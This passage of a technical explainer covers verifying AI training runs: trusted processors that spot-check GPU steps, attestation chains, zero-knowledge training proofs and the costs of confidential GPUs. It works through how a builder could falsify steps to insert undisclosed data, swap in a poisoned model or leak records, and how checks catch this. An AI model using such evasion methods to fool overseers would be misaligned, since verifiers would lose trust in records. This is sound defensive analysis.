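5. The core releases the seed for the noise. The core and the GPU both generate the same noise and apply the same update, so their copies of the weights stay in step.

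The core reveals the noise and decides whether to check a step only after it has the GPU's answer. A builder who knew in advance which steps the core would check could falsify the others, and one who knew the noise could cancel it out.

Training continues while other processor cores recompute the selected steps. The trusted core signs a certificate only after every check has passed.

The same method could support a general training record. The core would hash the declared dataset and run its checks on the same copy, so a GPU that trained on other records would return the wrong average. The paper cites earlier systems that spot-check GPU training without differential privacy, including AFTUNE, which covers outsourced fine-tuning.

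### What the checks cost

The designers fine-tuned two sizes each of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another language model from 2019, and trained the image classifier from scratch. The table shows slowdowns relative to private training on the same GPU without checks. The last column gives the estimated time to run everything inside the confidential virtual machine, without a GPU.

| Model | Steps checked | Slowdown | Time without a GPU |
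|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10% | 4.4% to 6.9% | 8.3 to 9.2 times as long |
| GPT-2 | 15% | 11.7% to 17.7% | 8.3 to 9.2 times as long |
| RoBERTa | 10% | 10.8% to 14.9% | 8.0 to 9.0 times as long |
| RoBERTa | 15% | 24.1% to 30.2% | 8.0 to 9.0 times as long |
| Image classifier | 2% | 13.0% | 20 times as long |
| Image classifier | 5% | 30.6% | 20 times as long |

Training slows only slightly as long as the trusted processor keeps up with the checks. If one check takes as long as 100 training steps and the processor checks a tenth of the steps, it must run at least ten checks in parallel to keep up. With the larger RoBERTa model, the processor fell behind at the higher checking rates and training had to wait.

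The test machine had an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, which is newer than the GPUs the system targets. The slowdown might be smaller with an older, slower GPU, because the processor would have more time for each check.

Training a large language model from scratch would be harder, because the GPU sends the core one number per trainable weight at every step. The language model tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. To train all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model, the GPU would have to send 32 gigabytes per step, at four bytes per number.

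### The chance of catching a falsified step

Suppose a builder falsifies k steps and the core checks each step independently with probability p. One falsified step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Falsified steps | Caught if p = 0.01 | Caught if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
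| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |

At a given checking rate, the chance of detection depends only on the number of falsified steps, not on the length of the run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* calculates its detection rate, 99.5% for 50 falsified steps at p = 0.1, from this formula rather than measuring it in trials. At the lower checking rates used for the image classifier, the formula gives 64% and 92%.

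A builder who wanted to add 300 undisclosed documents could fit them into five batches of 64. With p = 0.1, the core would have a 41% chance of catching this. Using the documents in each of ten passes through the data would produce 50 falsified steps and raise the chance to 99.5%.

The builder could also try again after being caught. A builder who escapes detection 59% of the time will probably succeed within two attempts. The core can prevent this by recording the failure and refusing to issue later certificates, but only if the machine has protected storage that the builder can't reset to an earlier state.

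### What a single altered step can do

In the simplest form of training, each step computes

new weights = old weights − r × gradient,

where r is a small number called the learning rate. If the GPU returned (old weights − target weights) / r as the gradient, the new weights would be exactly the target. One falsified step at the end of a run could therefore replace the whole model with PoisonGPT, and a core that checked 1% of steps would miss it 99 times out of 100.

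The core limits the gradient's length at every step, which blocks this attack. But a falsified gradient within the limit can still destroy the privacy guarantee. In the RoBERTa tests, the limit was 1, and the noise added to each number in the gradient had a typical size of 0.0025, enough to obscure one record among 256. A builder could submit a gradient that points one way if a certain person's record is in the data and the opposite way if it isn't. The two gradients differ by 2, about 800 times the noise, so one step could reveal whether the record was there.

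The designers acknowledge this worst case but focus on builders who want a more accurate model. They simulated such a builder by falsifying 50 well-chosen steps to steer the model toward one trained without privacy protection. This improved the score by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. They also tested two datasets for privacy loss, and the falsified steps did not make it measurably easier to tell whose records were in the training data. They therefore set the system to catch 50 falsified steps reliably and tolerate smaller numbers.

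That threshold depends on the builder's aim. The tests did not include backdoors, which may take only a few data points to plant. Falsifying more steps can also benefit the builder when the privacy guarantee is looser. In one such test, 120 falsified steps raised the image classifier's accuracy from 72% to 85%.

### Telling rounding from cheating

The core can't require the GPU's result to match its own exactly, because the two round differently. The difference is usually tiny, but on rare steps it is about ten times larger, typically when a record's gradient is almost exactly at the length limit. A tolerance small enough for the usual steps would stop honest runs, while one large enough for the rare steps would let a builder push every step slightly in a chosen direction.

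The core limits how much difference it tolerates over a whole run. For RoBERTa, it accepts a difference of up to 0.0016 times the length limit but adds it to a running total, and ends the run if the total passes 0.088. A builder who always stayed just below the tolerance would reach that total after about 55 checks. If a difference is larger, the core repeats the calculation at higher precision. It then accepts a difference of up to about 0.012, but no more than 25 times in a run.

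A builder can still hide small changes in the steps that the core doesn't check. For GPT-2 at p = 0.1, the designers prove that the chance of hiding changes totaling more than 9.5 times the length limit is at most 5%. In their tests, changes of that total size had about the same effect as nine or ten fully falsified steps. They estimate that an attack equivalent to 40 falsified steps would have a 95.8% chance of being detected if the tolerance hid ten of them, and a 98.5% chance if it hid none.

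The right tolerances depend on the GPU and on the software on both sides, so an operator who changes either has to test the tolerances again.

### Checking the program instead of the answer

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, take a different approach and attest the program that the GPU runs. Most of them work at NVIDIA, and they published the system in July. A GPU program, called a kernel, is started by a program on the main processor. For each start, WarpGuard records:

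- a hash of the kernel's instructions
- the launch settings, which determine how many parallel threads run
- the place in the main program that started the kernel
- the path the kernel takes through its own code.

A verifier compares these records with a list of permitted kernels, settings and paths. This can expose a modified kernel, a genuine kernel started in the wrong place, or an attack that makes a kernel jump to the wrong instructions. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced the last kind of attack, and WarpGuard detected it. Recording every thread separately would produce too much data, so WarpGuard makes one record for each group of up to 32 threads that execute the same instruction together.

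WarpGuard needs no special security hardware, and its tests used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. But the verifier has to trust the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's GPU software, so WarpGuard does not protect against a host operator who controls them.

WarpGuard is far from ready for training. Its tests on AI models only ran trained models, which took 1.9 to 6.9 times as long when it recorded each function and 15.5 to 120 times as long when it recorded every block of code. It doesn't support kernels that PyTorch generates during a run. In the prototype, a person has to compare kernels and settings with the permitted list, and the 64-bit hash function, FNV-1a, was not designed to resist deliberate collisions.

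Even a finished version of WarpGuard would not replace recomputation, because a GPU could run the right kernels on 300 undisclosed documents and still produce a flawless record.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of training is mathematical evidence that a declared training program turned particular data into particular weights. The builder first publishes commitments, which fix the data and weights as a hash would but keep them secret. The builder then computes a proof that anyone can check against the commitments. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure normally stays public, because the verifier needs to know what is being proved.

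Such a proof covers every step, so even a single falsified step would almost certainly be caught. The verifier also doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The obstacle is how long the proof takes to compute. Asokan contrasted Laminator with proofs that take 15 minutes per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching figure for Kaizen, a 2024 system tested on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights. Checking Kaizen's proof took 0.13 seconds.

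*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to fine-tuning language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For one step on one training example, computing the proof took about two to four minutes on an NVIDIA A100, and the commitments took another three to nine minutes. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an overview from November, still gives two to four minutes as the time needed to prove a fine-tuning step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

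That is a large improvement on Kaizen, given the size of the models, but it is still too slow for most purposes. AICert's sample job had 2,000 training examples. With one example per step, proving a single pass through them would take more than six days for the smallest model that Liao and colleagues tested. LoRA also keeps the number of trainable weights small, so we can't tell from these figures how long it would take to prove training from scratch.

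Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a test result instead of the training. The builder commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the builder can't adapt the weights to them. The builder then proves how well those weights perform on the questions. The estimated proving time, added up from measurements of the separate operations, is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the builder produced the weights, so a model trained on 300 undisclosed documents could pass as easily as one trained only on the declared data.

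## What each design protects during training: integrity and confidentiality

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an open language model with 31 billion weights on 40,000 doctors' letters, using a server with eight GPUs rented from a cloud company. The hospital group is the builder, the cloud company is the host operator, and the verifier is a health regulator that wants to know which data went into the model. Assume for now that the hardware works as designed and nobody has stolen a signing key.

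A training run could use a TPM, as AICert does, a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary GPU, as Atlas does, or a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, as PAL*M does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that trusted computers differ in the security properties they provide.

### Five acts on one run

In the table, "missed" means that the training record looks the same as the record of an honest run.

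| Act | TPM | Confidential virtual machine, ordinary GPU | Confidential virtual machine, confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder names a different dataset | Detected: its hash differs from the one in the TPM's quote | Detected: its hash differs from the one in the processor's quote | Detected: its hash differs from the one in the processor's quote |
| The builder edits the weights after the run | Detected: the new file's hash differs from the one in the TPM's quote | Detected: the new file's hash differs from the one in the processor's quote | Detected: the new file's hash differs from the one in the processor's quote |
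| The host operator changes memory during training | Missed: a TPM does not shield memory | Prevented in the virtual machine by the processor, but missed in the GPU | Prevented: the processor and the GPU both block the host |
| The host operator alters data on its way to the GPU | Missed: nothing checks the data on arrival | Missed: the data passes unencrypted through memory that the host can change | Detected: an authentication check fails and causes an error |
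| The host operator copies the weights | Missed: the host can read all the memory | Missed: the host can read the GPU's memory | Prevented: the host sees the weights only in encrypted form |

All three designs detect the builder's two acts if someone compares the hashes. If the hospital group keeps the weights and only lets doctors query the model through a website, the regulator has no weights file to hash. For this case, *PAL*M* defines a record linking the model's answer to the hash of the weights that produced it.

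The designs differ in how they deal with the host operator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains why encryption alone would not protect data on its way to the GPU. A host that changes encrypted data can't choose the result, but it can introduce errors that nobody notices. The sender therefore uses a secret key to compute an authentication tag for each message, and the receiver computes the tag again. If the host flips a single bit in a batch of letters, the tags differ and decryption fails.

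A confidential virtual machine doesn't protect the data it sends to an ordinary GPU. As with the H100, the data passes through memory that the host can read, but an ordinary GPU has no protected place to decrypt it, so every batch of letters is sent unencrypted. *PAL*M* notes that sending work to a standard GPU would not preserve integrity without additional measures. Recomputing randomly chosen steps is one such measure, but it doesn't stop the host from copying the weights.

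With the confidential GPU, the virtual machine must encrypt the finished weights before saving them to the host's disk. Because this run uses eight GPUs, the links between them also need protection. Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links, but Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, do not.

Mithril Security assumes that the cloud provider is honest, so it doesn't claim that AICert catches the acts a TPM misses. If the regulator accepts that assumption, the TPM's record of the data and software is good enough, but the provider could still read every patient's letter.

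None of the designs can stop the host operator from switching off the machine or withholding the quote. The regulator would notice that the record was missing but might not know why.

### Does a verifier who only wants traceability need secrecy?

The regulator might care only about where the weights came from. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that proving this requires no secrecy. It studies federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. Each one trains on its own machine and sends its updates to a coordinator, which combines them. Any participant could cheat, and the evidence of cheating would have to come from a machine that participant controls.

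Guo and colleagues propose an "exclave", a protected environment that guarantees only integrity. The operator can read everything inside it but change nothing. After each task, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the code, the inputs and the outputs. The only secret is the hardware's signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. An auditor links records whose hashes match. In a test with synthetic records, checking 1,000 rounds of training by 100 participants took 19 seconds.

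They argue mainly that relying on secrecy makes integrity more fragile. In many existing systems, the hardware certifies a second key, which software in the protected environment uses for its network connection. Anything sent over that connection is then accepted as the approved program's output. Attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory, for example by observing the processor's timing. An operator who extracted the connection key could send false weights and still pass attestation. Having the hardware sign the hashes directly removes the need for this key.

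Exclaves need a change to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make, so Guo and colleagues built their prototype with a virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine. They acknowledge that this design is slightly weaker because the virtual TPM shares parts of the main processor with programs the operator controls.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that integrity depends on it, starting with the link to the GPU. The GPU can recognize altered data only because the host doesn't know the key used to compute the data's authentication tags. On current systems, ordinary software in the virtual machine uses that key, so a host that could read all of the virtual machine's memory could take the key, alter a batch of letters and compute a valid tag. Guo and colleagues ran their GPU tests on H100s in confidential mode, so the integrity of those runs also depended on keeping the key secret. Spot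 checks also depend on keeping secret which steps will be checked.

Secrecy also matters in practice because the hospital group may be unwilling, or legally unable, to put patients' letters on a machine whose operator can read them. In that case the run would not take place there, and the regulator would have nothing to trace.

Traceability therefore requires some keys to stay secret, but not the data or the weights. If the dataset and the finished model are both public, the host can read them without harm. In practice, though, a verifier who wants to protect the running computation from the host can't easily get integrity without confidentiality. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe several confidential modes for NVIDIA's GPUs, and none of them authenticates data without also encrypting it, so the builder bears the overhead of both.

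### Secrecy from the host and secrecy from the verifier

In both designs, the regulator sees only a hash of the letters, so the hospital group doesn't need a confidential GPU to hide them from the regulator. The cloud company can read the letters with a TPM, but a confidential GPU hides them from the company too.

But a plain hash hides only what the verifier can't guess. If the regulator suspects that the hospital group trained on a public collection of medical texts, it can download the collection, hash it and compare the two hashes. This is useful for tracing public data, but the same method can expose private information. Suppose the regulator knows everything in the letters except one patient's test result, which is either positive or negative. It can hash both versions of the dataset and see which one matches the original hash.

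Small files are especially easy to guess. If a settings file combines one of 20 plausible learning rates, one of 10 batch sizes and one of 1,000 random seeds, there are only 200,000 possible files, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in about a second.

The multiset hash in PAL*M can reveal more, because it multiplies the hashes of individual records. Suppose the hospital group publishes the records of two runs that each read every letter once, and the second run used one extra letter. Dividing the second hash by the first gives the hash of that letter. In the earlier toy example with the prime 101, the first two records gave 39 and all three gave 75. The third record's hash must be 33, since 39 times 33 leaves a remainder of 75 when divided by 101. Anyone could then test guesses about the extra letter without knowing any of the others, which an ordinary hash of the whole dataset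 would not allow.

Guo and colleagues prevent guessing by combining the dataset's hash with a salt, a random number. If the builder keeps the salt secret, nobody else can test a guess. The builder can't later claim to have used another dataset, because no other pair of dataset and salt would produce the same value. But the regulator can no longer recognize a public dataset unless the builder reveals the salt. It can still follow an unknown dataset from one stage to the next by matching the salted hashes.

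### What confidential mode costs in training

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. It mainly slows communication, such as sending commands and data from the CPU to the GPU and exchanging results between GPUs.

Few studies have measured how these protections affect training on real hardware. Guo and colleagues trained two small models on four H100s, each in its own virtual machine. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned larger models on eight GPUs at Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in protected hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports results for two in-house models at another company, Confidential.ai. The table compares each job with the same job on an unprotected system. The H200 is a Hopper GPU, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell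 GPUs.

| Training job | GPUs | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2, 82 million weights | 4 H100s | 1% | Guo and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 4 H100s | 4% | Guo and colleagues |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, all trained | 8 H200s | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, LoRA | 8 H200s | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, all trained | 8 B300s | 27% | Verma and Drean |
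| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, LoRA | 8 B300s | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| In-house model, about 43 billion weights, part used for each token | 8 B200s | 11% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| In-house model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 13% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| In-house model, 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 24% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |

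Verma and Drean report throughput losses of 18.0% to 32.3%, which the table converts to extra time. They ran each job only once with confidential mode and once without.

If the hospital group's run resembled the Gemma 4 job with LoRA, a ten-hour run on eight H200s would take almost 15 hours in confidential mode. A ten-hour run that trained all the weights would take a little over 12. Confidential mode slows LoRA more because LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step but leaves much of the communication. If confidential mode added half a second to each step, a one-second step would take 50% longer, but a 2.5-second step would take only 20% longer. PAL*M's own hashing and signing would lengthen a fine-tuning run by up to another 2.3%.

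None of the three sources states the batch size for its training runs, which affects the slowdown because larger batches spread the fixed overhead over more arithmetic. The small slowdowns Guo and colleagues found also depend on their setup, in which the GPUs trained separately and combined their results only once in each of ten rounds. GPUs that share a model normally exchange results at every step.

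### Encrypted links between GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. In its tests on four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of large direct transfers by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt these links. This suggests that encryption is not the main cause of the delay. They suspect a fixed setup overhead in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect. The Confidential.ai tests compared Blackwell GPUs with all of confidential mode on or off, so they can't separate the overhead of encryption from that of setup.

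In confidential mode, Blackwell also loses the ability to have the switch that connects the GPUs add up their results. It treats the switch as untrusted and sends it only encrypted numbers, which the switch can't add, so the GPUs have to exchange the numbers and add them themselves. Hopper treats the switch as trusted, so the switch can still do the additions. Part of Blackwell's extra overhead therefore comes from protection that Hopper lacks.

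An earlier estimate was much higher. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the encryption with their own programs because they had no NVIDIA software for confidential training on several GPUs. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2 XL with a batch size of one, it took 41.6 times as long.

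Their analysis helps to explain why frequent exchanges are expensive. If n GPUs combine their gradients k times per step by passing them around a ring, each GPU has to perform

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption or decryption operations, each with an authentication check. GPT-2 XL combined its gradients 142 times per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Bundling the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. The later measurements on real hardware show that the simulation greatly overstated the cost for ordinary training jobs, but bundling remains a sensible way to reduce it.

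### Why inference figures are a poor guide to training

Most published performance measurements cover inference, which means running a finished model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance for inference. Independent results vary widely with the software and the number of requests the system handles at once.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% between normal and confidential runs of two models on a single H100, relative to the slower, confidential run. The table's figures are smaller because it uses the normal run as the baseline, as the other sources do.

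| Model | GPUs | Load | Lost throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests per second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once | under 1% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
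| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 4 B200s | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | about 3% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* |
| Kimi K2.6, standard software | 8 B300s | 1 short request | about 50% | Verma and Drean |

Loading a model is also slow, because its weights must pass through the encrypted link to the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports 45% to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode in a test that repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100's memory. A training run normally loads its model only once, so it would rarely face this delay.

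The adapted software recovers most of the loss in inference by changing how the processor collects each new token from the GPU. In standard software, confidential mode makes the processor wait for that token before it can prepare the next step. Training produces no such tokens to collect, and the adaptation would not speed up the exchange of gradients between GPUs. The hospital group should therefore base its budget on the training measurements, even if a vendor quotes a loss of only 2%.

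## Who holds the keys and the machines

The hospital group's regulator has so far assumed that the hardware works as designed and that nobody has stolen a signing key. Without those assumptions, it can trust a training record only as much as it trusts the companies that issue the keys, the people who write the software and anyone who can open the server.

### The links behind a TPM quote

A verifier who accepts a record like AICert's relies on four links. If any of them fails, the record can still pass every check.

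| Link | Who is responsible | What the verifier loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The TPM and its signing key | The chip's maker, or the cloud provider for a virtual TPM | Everything: whoever controls the key can sign a quote for a run that never took place |
| Firmware | The server's maker or the cloud provider | The boot measurements: bad firmware can report the approved operating system and start a different one |
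| Base image | Whoever builds the operating system (Mithril, for AICert) | Protection during the run: a backdoor can let someone change the data or weights in memory |
| Measuring software | Whoever writes it (Mithril, for AICert) | The link between data and weights: the program can hash one dataset and train on another |

If someone finds a backdoor in the base image, the measurements in old quotes identify every training run that used that image. Quotes forged with a stolen signing key can't be detected this way, because the thief can sign whatever measurements the verifier expects.

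### Physical and virtual TPMs

A physical TPM is a separate chip with its own storage. Virtual machines on the same server can't safely share one, so cloud providers give each machine a virtual TPM. A virtual TPM typically keeps its permanent storage in a file on the host, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a review of confidential virtual machines from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Encrypting the file hides its contents but doesn't by itself stop someone from altering it or restoring an older copy.

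The providers disclose who controls these virtual TPMs. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes a machine as "software attested" if its measurements depend on a virtual TPM managed by the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines. Google also controls the virtual firmware that takes the first measurements and issues the certificate for the virtual TPM's key.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, sets up the endorsement key when it creates the virtual machine, and its hypervisor signs the attestation document. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCRs 0 and 1 always hold constant values so that AWS can update the early boot code safely. A verifier therefore can't use those registers to tell which version of that code ran.

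With a virtual TPM of this kind, the provider could falsify both the signature and the contents of memory. Mithril Security accepts both risks by treating the cloud provider as trusted. A physical TPM would keep the signing key from the provider, but the provider could still change the data or weights in an ordinary machine's memory.

### A virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine

*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) argues that having to trust the provider's virtual TPM conflicts with confidential computing. Its prototype runs the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, isolated from the host and the machine's own operating system.

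Microsoft uses a similar arrangement for Azure's confidential virtual machines. The virtual TPM runs in a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software that sits inside the confidential virtual machine but beneath its operating system. Microsoft describes the chain of evidence, which works as follows:

1. The processor measures the paravisor, including the virtual TPM, and the virtual firmware.
2. The processor signs a report that contains these measurements and a hash covering the virtual TPM's public attestation key. AMD or Intel certifies the processor's signing key.
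3. The virtual TPM records measurements of the operating system in its PCRs and signs a quote over them.

The verifier uses the processor's certificate to check the report, the report to check the virtual TPM's key, and that key to check the quote. This moves the root of trust for the quote from the cloud provider to the processor. Azure also issues a certificate for the virtual TPM's key, but the verifier doesn't need to rely on it.

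The TPM design and the confidential design can work together. A server program like AICert's could extend the same PCRs with the hashes of the dataset and weights, while the processor protects the virtual TPM and the virtual machine's memory from the host. Adding a confidential GPU would also protect the weights from the host during training.

Some confidential virtual machines still use a virtual TPM that the provider runs. On Google's machines with SEV-SNP, AMD's current confidential computing technology, the hardware signs only the launch measurements. Later measurements go into Google's virtual TPM, so a training hash in one of its PCRs would depend on Google's signature. A builder could avoid this by putting the hash in the 64 bytes of custom data that AMD's attestation report allows. On Google's TDX machines, users can extend RTMR 3 with the hash, and the processor's quote covers that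 register.

Azure protects the virtual TPM from Microsoft's host software, but the verifier still relies on Microsoft's paravisor. When Eisoldt and colleagues examined Azure's AMD machines, the paravisor and virtual firmware were closed-source, so customers could not rebuild them to check the measurements. Microsoft was developing an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, but these machines did not yet use it.

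Amazon published its virtual firmware, and customers could reproduce the firmware's measurement, but a closed-source Amazon tool modified the operating system image before launch. Google's virtual firmware was closed-source. Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that every offering they studied still required customers to trust the cloud provider.

Some customers can accept that. Companies that pool data for a joint project, for example, may worry more about one another than about the cloud provider. A hospital group in Germany may have less choice, because the certification body gematik requires technical measures that prevent infrastructure providers from accessing the cryptographic keys of certain health services.

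### The links behind a confidential GPU's record

A record like PAL*M's depends on more companies than a TPM record does, but the verifier doesn't have to trust the host operator's software.

| Link | What it contributes | What the verifier loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Processor vendor | Certifies the key behind the processor's quote | Everything: a false quote can contain any training hashes |
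| NVIDIA | Certifies the GPU and publishes its reference values | Evidence that the GPU was genuine and protected the weights |
| Closed firmware | Isolates the virtual machine and the GPU from the host | Protection during the run, even if every measurement matches |
| Attestation services | Check the evidence and sign a verdict | The verdict, although the verifier can check the original evidence again |
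| Guest image | Supplies the operating system and GPU driver | Protection from tampering inside the virtual machine, including the encrypted session with the GPU |
| Measuring software | Hashes the data, code, settings and weights | The link between data and weights |

A failure at the processor vendor is worse than one at NVIDIA, because the training hashes are in the processor's quote. If someone forged a GPU report, the verifier could still use the processor's quote to check which dataset the virtual machine had loaded, but would not know whether the GPU had protected the training from interference. A genuine GPU report would not reveal a forged processor quote, because it contains nothing about the run.

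NVIDIA's certificate chain ends in the company's own root certificate, and outsiders can inspect little of the system behind it. NVIDIA has published its kernel driver and attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues report that most other parts exist only inside the GPU or as compiled files. They could not establish which of two security processors in the H100 produces the attestation report; an NVIDIA talk indicated one, and the company's patents indicated the other.

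Google relies on Secure Boot, which loads only signed software, to check the GPU driver. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes an official driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU. It also lists a known fault that can make GPU attestation fail because one measurement doesn't match. Google's workaround is to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

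Attestation services can also fail without any attack. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's combined service returns an error instead of a signed result. A builder that saved the original evidence could have it checked later.

### What CENSUS could check

CENSUS's April 2025 study, which used early-access machines on Google Cloud, shows how much of this chain an outside company could verify.

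| Component | What CENSUS found |
|---|---|
| Operating system, RTMR 1 | The value matched the one that CENSUS had calculated in advance |
| Google's virtual firmware, MRTD | Google's tool could reproduce the measurement, but Google did not publish the source code |
| Intel's quoting enclave | CENSUS rebuilt the program from source, and its hash matched |
| RTMR 0 | CENSUS did not calculate the value in advance, because it varies more |
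| Intel's TDX module | Intel provided no way for outsiders to rebuild the module and check its measurement |

The match for the virtual firmware is weaker evidence than the match for the quoting enclave. It shows that the machine ran the firmware Google had approved, but a verifier can't read the source to see what that firmware does. For the TDX module, the verifier has to accept a known good value from a vendor. The field in the quote that should identify the module's signer was empty in the tests. Intel said this is normal when Intel itself is the signer.

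Intel and Google have since examined the TDX module together, as Valamehr (2026) describes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. They found a flaw that could let a hostile host take complete control of a confidential virtual machine. Relying on measurements alone is therefore dangerous, because a flawed module still produces the expected measurement if nobody has altered it.

CENSUS also found that trust was concentrated in Intel. Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore sign an altered quote, and the certificates would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, and there is no evidence that Intel has done it, but a regulator would have no technical way to rule it out.

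A verifier who accepts the verdict of Intel's attestation service without comparing it with the original quote trusts the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during its tests that showed why this comparison matters, and reported it to Intel. Checking the quote directly takes more work but removes the need to trust the service.

CENSUS sent the first version of its report to Google and Intel for comment on April 16, 2025. The revised version, dated nine days later, includes no reply from either company. The report concluded that the basic attestation and isolation generally worked as intended.

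### When the builder owns the data center

Confidential computing was designed for customers who rent machines and don't trust the host's software. Its threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to resist, excludes active tampering with the hardware, which the data center's physical security is expected to prevent. This makes sense if the host operator is a cloud company that would gain nothing by falsifying a customer's training record.

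That reasoning fails for a laboratory with its own data center, because it can work on its servers unobserved. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that researchers with physical access to servers have obtained attestation keys and falsely passed GPU attestation. A stolen processor key is the worst failure in the table for a verifier, because the signature would no longer show that the processor produced the quote.

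The vendors have not promised to prevent this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope despite the research, and AMD took the same position. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU.

A TPM doesn't solve the problem either, because the laboratory would control it too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, among the field's open challenges.

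### Putting the servers in other hands

The simplest remedy is for the builder to train on machines that someone else owns and guards. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data center as a neutral third party because the provider would lose more in reputation and future business from a physical attack than it could gain. That assumption is weaker if the provider has invested in the builder or gets much of its revenue from the builder.

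The verifier also needs evidence that the run took place in that data center. *Proof of Cloud* links the quote to the TPM for this purpose. If an attacker breaks this link, the verifier still has the usual protection of a confidential virtual machine, but no longer knows who had physical control of the hardware it ran on. CNCF (2025), an open-source software foundation, published a design that also combines the two kinds of hardware. In it, the server's physical TPM helps certify the key of a virtual TPM that measures the confidential virtual machine.

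### Enclosures and inspections

A laboratory that keeps its own servers could instead make tampering visible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adapting existing seals, locks and cameras for data centers that are already running. It estimates that this could be in place within one to three years, after two to ten person-years of development.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger enclosure around the AI chip and a second processor that helps verify the chip's work. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the private key that signs the chip's claims and could also permanently disable the chip. Erasing the key would stop the attacker from signing false records, whereas a broken seal only helps if someone notices it.

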